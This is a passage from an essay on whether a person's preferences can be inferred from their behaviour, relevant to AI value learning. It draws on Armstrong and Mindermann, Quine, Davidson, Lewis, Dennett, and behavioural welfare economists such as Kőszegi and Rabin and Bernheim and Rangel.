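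Predicting what people would call a mistake is a factual task, and more data and better models can improve it. Relying on the prediction also requires an assumption about whose judgements to trust and in what circumstances. Someone who takes a friend's advice about their own weaknesses makes a similar assumption. It may be well founded if the friend knows them well and has been right before. But deciding whether the friend was right also takes judgement, so behaviour alone never supports the assumption.

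AI developers now write some of these assumptions down. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic announced a document for training its models. The document explains why the models should act in certain ways and generally gives top priority to not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks models to serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of those values.

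OpenAI's rule gives what people ask for more weight than what they do, which is a normative assumption that anyone can read and criticise. It works well for the student who says, "Help me finish by Friday," and then spends the evening watching television. It doesn't resolve the locked phone case, because both of the student's requests are instructions. OpenAI expects more capable models to use judgement when instructions don't settle what to do.

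## Whether there is a fact about what a person wants

When several planner-reward pairs fit everything a person would do, one of them may still be right, even though behaviour doesn't show which. Or there may be no fact that makes any of them right. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, though nobody will ever learn it. Hamlet had no definite number, because Shakespeare never gave him one and nothing else could settle it. If there is a fact about what a person wants, a machine that adopts the wrong pair has made an error, and evidence from the brain might correct it. If there isn't, somebody has to decide what the machine should serve.

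### Translation and charity

Philosophers have had a similar argument about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local word for "same", and a suitable translation of that word would make the answers fit "rabbit parts" too. Quine assumed the linguist knew everything the speakers are disposed to say, the linguistic equivalent of Christiano's table. He concluded that rival translations would still fit, and that no fact, not even one from a complete physics, would make one of them correct.

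Donald Davidson pointed out that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. The friend may have misjudged the mast or may use the word differently from us. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, we interpret people as mostly consistent and mostly right, so if the friend has a good view, we should conclude that they use the word differently. He thought interpreters have no choice about this, because a creature that seemed wrong about nearly everything wouldn't count as having beliefs. He expected some ambiguity to remain, but compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

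In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis extended the principle of charity to desires. He began with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked which beliefs, desires and meanings those facts determine. He stressed that he wasn't asking how anyone could find this out. One of his constraints, *rationalisation*, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, his version of charity, is that they should be roughly the ones a person with Karl's history ought to have.

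These constraints work together. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. He thinks the chance of rain is $q$, and staying dry in the rain is worth $v$ to him, in units where the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella is 1. Taking it makes sense if $qv > 1$. He might expect rain and mildly dislike getting wet ($q = 0.8$, $v = 2$), or he might think rain very unlikely and be terrified of it ($q = 0.01$, $v = 200$). If he has just read a forecast that gives an 80% chance of rain, charity implies that he believes it. His behaviour then shows that $v$ is above 1.25, and charity also counts against an extreme terror that nothing in his life explains.

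Lewis's constraints exclude all three degenerate pairs. Rationalisation excludes a person who wants nothing and a person who always does what they least want, because neither has a good reason for their actions. That constraint alone would allow a person who wants to do exactly what they do, but charity excludes them because nobody ought to have a basic desire to make one particular list of movements. Lewis's example of a desire this hard to understand, borrowed from Elizabeth Anscombe, is a man who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason.

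Charity is less helpful with ordinary mistakes. Applied too simply, it favours the interpretation that the student judged the work correctly and hardly cared about the deadline, because that interpretation attributes no false beliefs to the student. Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* in 1973, which lets interpreters attribute a mistake when they can explain how someone came to make it, as they could with the planning fallacy. But an interpreter who uses this principle must already know a lot about how people make mistakes.

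### Stances for prediction and stances for helping

Daniel Dennett argued that talk of beliefs and desires is justified because it helps us predict behaviour. When we take his *intentional stance* toward something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People predict a chess program's moves this way, without studying its code.

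In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy wine on the way. An Earthling who overhears her side of the call predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every turn of the wheels, and can't understand how the Earthling managed it so easily. Dennett argued that Martians who never used the intentional stance would be missing real patterns in human behaviour. But the stance wouldn't make their predictions more accurate, and the same is true of a machine with the complete table. Dennett also accepted, in *Real Patterns* (1991), that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially without any deeper fact to decide between them.

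Armstrong's *preference stance* has a different purpose, which is to find out how to help a person. Someone who takes it treats the person as having preferences but possibly pursuing them badly. Prediction can't justify choosing one such interpretation over another, because all compatible pairs predict equally well. Armstrong concludes that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation rather than a fact about the world. In his view, a machine would not be wrong if it predicted people perfectly and decided that they were all fully rational.

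One reader objected that competently seeking good outcomes and reliably failing to reach bad ones might still be different things for a physical person to do, even if their formal descriptions are equally simple. Armstrong replied that the first description seems more natural only because people interpret each other through empathy. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning for the same reason, although it is much more complicated than electromagnetism for anyone without a human mind to draw on.

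This shows that an interpretation can feel simple without being true, but not that there is no truth about what people want. Empathy also works better for people than for the weather, because a human brain is a fairly good model of another human brain and a poor model of a thunderstorm.

### Learning values or defining them

*Learning values, or defining them?* by Armstrong compares two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. We may never find it, but we think that it is either there or not. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. We already know everything relevant about the match, and the answer depends on whether "won" refers to the official result or to what should have happened under the rules.

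Papers on learning values often say that people have a true reward function $R$ and then propose a procedure $P$ for estimating it. Armstrong thinks most of them are really proposing $P$ as a definition of $R$. When $P$ gives a strange answer, researchers who believe in a true $R$ will try to make $P$ converge on it, while those who see $P$ as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. For example, if someone's values are defined as whatever they would endorse after a long conversation, a persuasive machine can change the answer, and predicting the conversation more accurately wouldn't prevent that. Armstrong recommends focusing on $P$ even if a true $R$ exists, because nobody has defined $R$ well enough to say what converging on it would mean.

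That is good practical advice, but we can't define things however we like. Without the disputed goal, the match would have ended 1–1, so people can reasonably disagree about whether Argentina deserved the win, but no sensible definition makes Brazil the winner. Similarly, there might be no fact about whether someone really wants cake or salad, but it is still plainly false that they want to be poisoned.

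### Is this Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"?

When Armstrong and Mindermann liken their result to Hume's point that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is", behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". Taken literally, the comparison is doubtful. A doctor can know that a patient wants antibiotics and still think that the patient shouldn't have them. What someone wants is a descriptive question about their psychology, so inferring it from behaviour is a step from one "is" to another. Armstrong and Mindermann also express their result in terms of probability:

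$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

According to this argument, nobody can calculate how strongly a policy supports a reward function without first deciding how likely each planner is. But interpreting a thermometer reading involves the same problem. A reading of 22 degrees could come from an accurate thermometer in a room at 22 degrees, or from one that reads two degrees too high in a room at 20. We have to assume something about the thermometer to interpret the reading, yet nobody would call that assumption normative.

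Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational. The first kind of belief is factual. For example, "students rarely want to miss deadlines" is true or false, though testing it involves interpreting other students. The second kind is evaluative. Treating regret as a sign of a mistake assumes that people ought to choose whatever has the highest expected return, a standard Allais would have rejected in some cases.

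Values also matter when a person has conflicting wants. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish to quit. A complete description of the smoker would include both wants, but we couldn't derive from it which one a machine should act on. Hume's gap therefore matters when choosing a pair for a machine to serve, but the theorem is about a different gap, between behaviour and its causes.

### Using bets to reveal mistakes

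Economists have traditionally inferred what is good for people from their choices, on the assumption that people choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even perfect rationality isn't enough to justify this inference, because people may also care about which options they had. Someone who always shares with others may enjoy giving, or may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity. Their extreme example is a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death, but would most like to have death imposed on her without a choice. Letting her choose whether to have a choice wouldn't reveal this preference, because that is also a choice.

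Nobody believes this about anyone, and Kőszegi and Rabin don't suggest we should. They argue that we need common sense, as well as evidence of people's choices, to rule it out. They then show how a few sensible assumptions let us infer both a person's mistakes and their preferences from their choices. Suppose a woman bets on a fair coin.

| Previous flips | Bet she chooses | Average winnings | Bet she rejects | Average winnings |
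|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $105 | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $102.50 |
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $102.50 | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $105 |

After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake and gives up money to bet on heads. If she cares only about her average winnings, her choice after three heads shows that she thinks the chance of tails is above about 54%. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

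Now the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. If she thinks tails has a 60% chance, and each extra piece of fruit is worth as much as the last, then

$$0.4 \times 4a + 0.6 \times 4o > 0.4 \times 5o + 0.6 \times 5a,$$

where $a$ and $o$ are the values of an apple and an orange. This simplifies to $o > 3.5a$, so she likes oranges much more than apples. An observer who assumed that she knew the true odds couldn't explain the choice with any positive values, because at even odds she is simply giving up fruit.

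A helper could use this to choose a coin for her. Suppose the choice is between the old coin, after three heads, and a fresh coin with slightly worse prizes. One bet on the fresh coin pays $120 or $89, and the other pays $84 or $120. She would bet sensibly on the fresh coin and win $104.50 on average, $2 more than she would win on the old one. The helper should give her the fresh coin even if she would rather bet on the old one.

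This method learns how someone errs where their goal is obvious and applies the result where it isn't, much like Shah and colleagues' algorithm that is given some of a person's rewards. It assumes that her desire for money doesn't depend on how the coin lands. She might instead know the odds and enjoy betting against streaks, in which case her choice of fruit would reveal very little. Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky" in their fuller account, *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). They favour the gambler's fallacy because it is a natural explanation that also applies to new situations.

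The method is less decisive when two kinds of mistake are plausible. In another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. Her prediction was wrong, but the reason is unclear. She may not have appreciated how bad the pain would be, in which case a helper should respect her later choice, or she may have lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case a helper should hold her to the earlier one. Kőszegi and Rabin treat beliefs and utilities as real mental states and expect economists to look for other behaviour that would distinguish the two explanations. But the evidence might also show that she cares about both avoiding the pain and giving birth without anaesthetic, and has never settled which matters more.

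### Welfare without true preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of what people truly prefer. They argue that choices can guide policy simply because they are the person's choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. Their criterion ranks one option above another only when the person's choices never conflict about it:

$$x \,P^{*}\, y \quad\text{if the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available.}$$

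Suppose someone can have salad, cake or stale bread for dinner. They choose salad if they have to commit in the morning and cake if they decide in the evening. They never choose the bread when salad or cake is available. By this criterion, salad and cake are both better than bread, but neither is better than the other. A machine could replace the bread with salad or cake and leave the choice between those two to the person.

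The criterion can never produce a cycle in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$. With such a cycle, the person could not choose any of the three, because each would lose to another available option, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. They also prove that, of all the criteria that never overrule a person's choices, theirs settles the most comparisons.

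The criterion never overrules a person's choices, which is also its main limitation, because Christiano wanted machines to improve on human decisions. Bernheim and Rangel address this by excluding some choices from the evidence. For example, if someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should ignore that choice. The student's choice of an easy pace could also be excluded if there were independent evidence that the student misjudged the work.

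The choice between cake and salad is harder to judge. Some people would trust the morning's choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the evening's because people appreciate food properly only when it is in front of them. Asking the person which choice should count doesn't resolve this, because they would have to answer in the morning or earlier, and their answer would be another choice made at a distance from the food. Bernheim and Rangel therefore need a judgement about which choices deserve respect, even though they don't need a reward function.

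### No rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The plan to keep someone's reward function $R$ and replace their planner with a perfect one treats people the same way, because it assumes that $R$ already exists and is complete.

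In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues test the idea of a hidden preference by imagining Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but these facts might not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take the more prominent one without making any error of reasoning. If we insisted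 that a rational person must always have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner could invent one, but the people running the cafeteria couldn't learn from it what Joe had wanted all along.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when someone pays more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also don't object to making inconsistent preferences consistent so that a model can use them, provided nobody claims to have discovered the person's real preferences. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes, but this doesn't show which home is the person's real one.

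Their argument shows that better reasoning need not produce a complete set of preferences. It doesn't show that people have no preferences beneath their mistakes, and correcting mistakes may not require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well they reason. An essay on an LSE blog takes a middle position, suggesting that desires for things like health and taste are vague, so there may be several acceptable ways to balance them. If so, we should accept each of a person's inconsistent choices unless we have a specific reason, such as a false belief, to think one was a mistake.

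If people's choices change with the context, we can't hold both that their choices are always right and that what is good for them stays the same. Any rule for resolving these conflicts must therefore reject at least one of these principles. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies theories by which of the two they use. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) conclude that economists should state openly which values they rely on.

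### What a goal is

Researchers in AI and cognitive science have recently asked what a goal is. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. They suggest that a reward function is also only a form, and that its meaning is the ranking of policies it produces, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

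This standard removes some apparent disagreements about what people want. Under it, the student who wants the paper on track and the one who enjoys writing have the same goal, at least until a co-author takes over the work. We have to decide which other environments count before we can say what either student wants.

Abel and Ho discuss a theorem showing that some wants also have no matching reward function. In the salad and cake world, suppose someone only wants to eat what they planned, whichever food that is. Two policies are good (salad both times or cake both times) and two are bad. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for planning salad and cake, and $c$ and $d$ the rewards for eating them, after any discounting. The good policies return $a + c$ and $b + d$, and the bad ones $a + d$ and $b + c$. Both pairs have the same total, so the good policies can't both return more than both bad ones.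 Adding the morning's plan to the description of the evening would let a reward function capture this want, but an observer could search every reward function of the original kind and miss it, even though it is an ordinary want.

Abel and Ho also treat directing behaviour rationally as a key property of goals. They distinguish goals from habits, which may not be rational, and from desires, which may not affect behaviour. Psychologists test whether an animal has a goal or a habit by, for example, moving the water in a maze. A rat that stops going to the old place was pursuing the water, while one that keeps going there may just have a habit. On this view, someone who always does the opposite of what would achieve $R$ doesn't have the goal $R$, so the meaning of the word "goal" excludes the sign-reversed pair. But a smoker's wish to quit wouldn't count as a goal if it never changed what the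 smoker did, and many people would want a machine to take that wish seriously.

### How much room interpretation leaves

Realists about wants can accept that behaviour alone doesn't settle what a person wants, but reply that it is never the only constraint. Lewis thought that if all the constraints anyone had found still allowed two perfect but different interpretations of a person, this would prove that some were still missing. Dennett made a related point with a tiny crossword that has two complete solutions. Such puzzles are hard to construct, and larger ones are harder. A person's life is like a very large crossword, because an explanation of why they ate cake on Tuesday also has to fit what they say to their doctor, what they envy in their friends and what they cook for their children.

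The sign-reversed pair fits a whole life as easily as one meal, so enlarging the grid doesn't exclude it. Principles such as charity and rationalisation have to exclude it. Lewis stated these principles using words like "ought" and "reasonable", which people understand but a programmer would have to define. So even if he was right that the facts about Karl settle what Karl wants, a machine with all those facts might not be able to work it out.

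Lewis also seems too confident that there is always a single answer. Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit, and it isn't clear what a missing constraint would add. But a few gaps like this can produce a huge number of acceptable interpretations without leaving much in doubt. Suppose a thousand of someone's preferences matter to a machine, and every reasonable interpretation agrees on 980 of them. If the other 20 could each go either way independently, there are about a million acceptable accounts of what the person wants, but the machine could still act confidently on the 980.

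The same is true of a single preference. If a student would pay $3.12 for a mug but wouldn't sell one they owned for less than $7.12, there may be no fact about what the mug is worth to them. A machine trading on the student's behalf could still buy one for $2 or sell one for $8.
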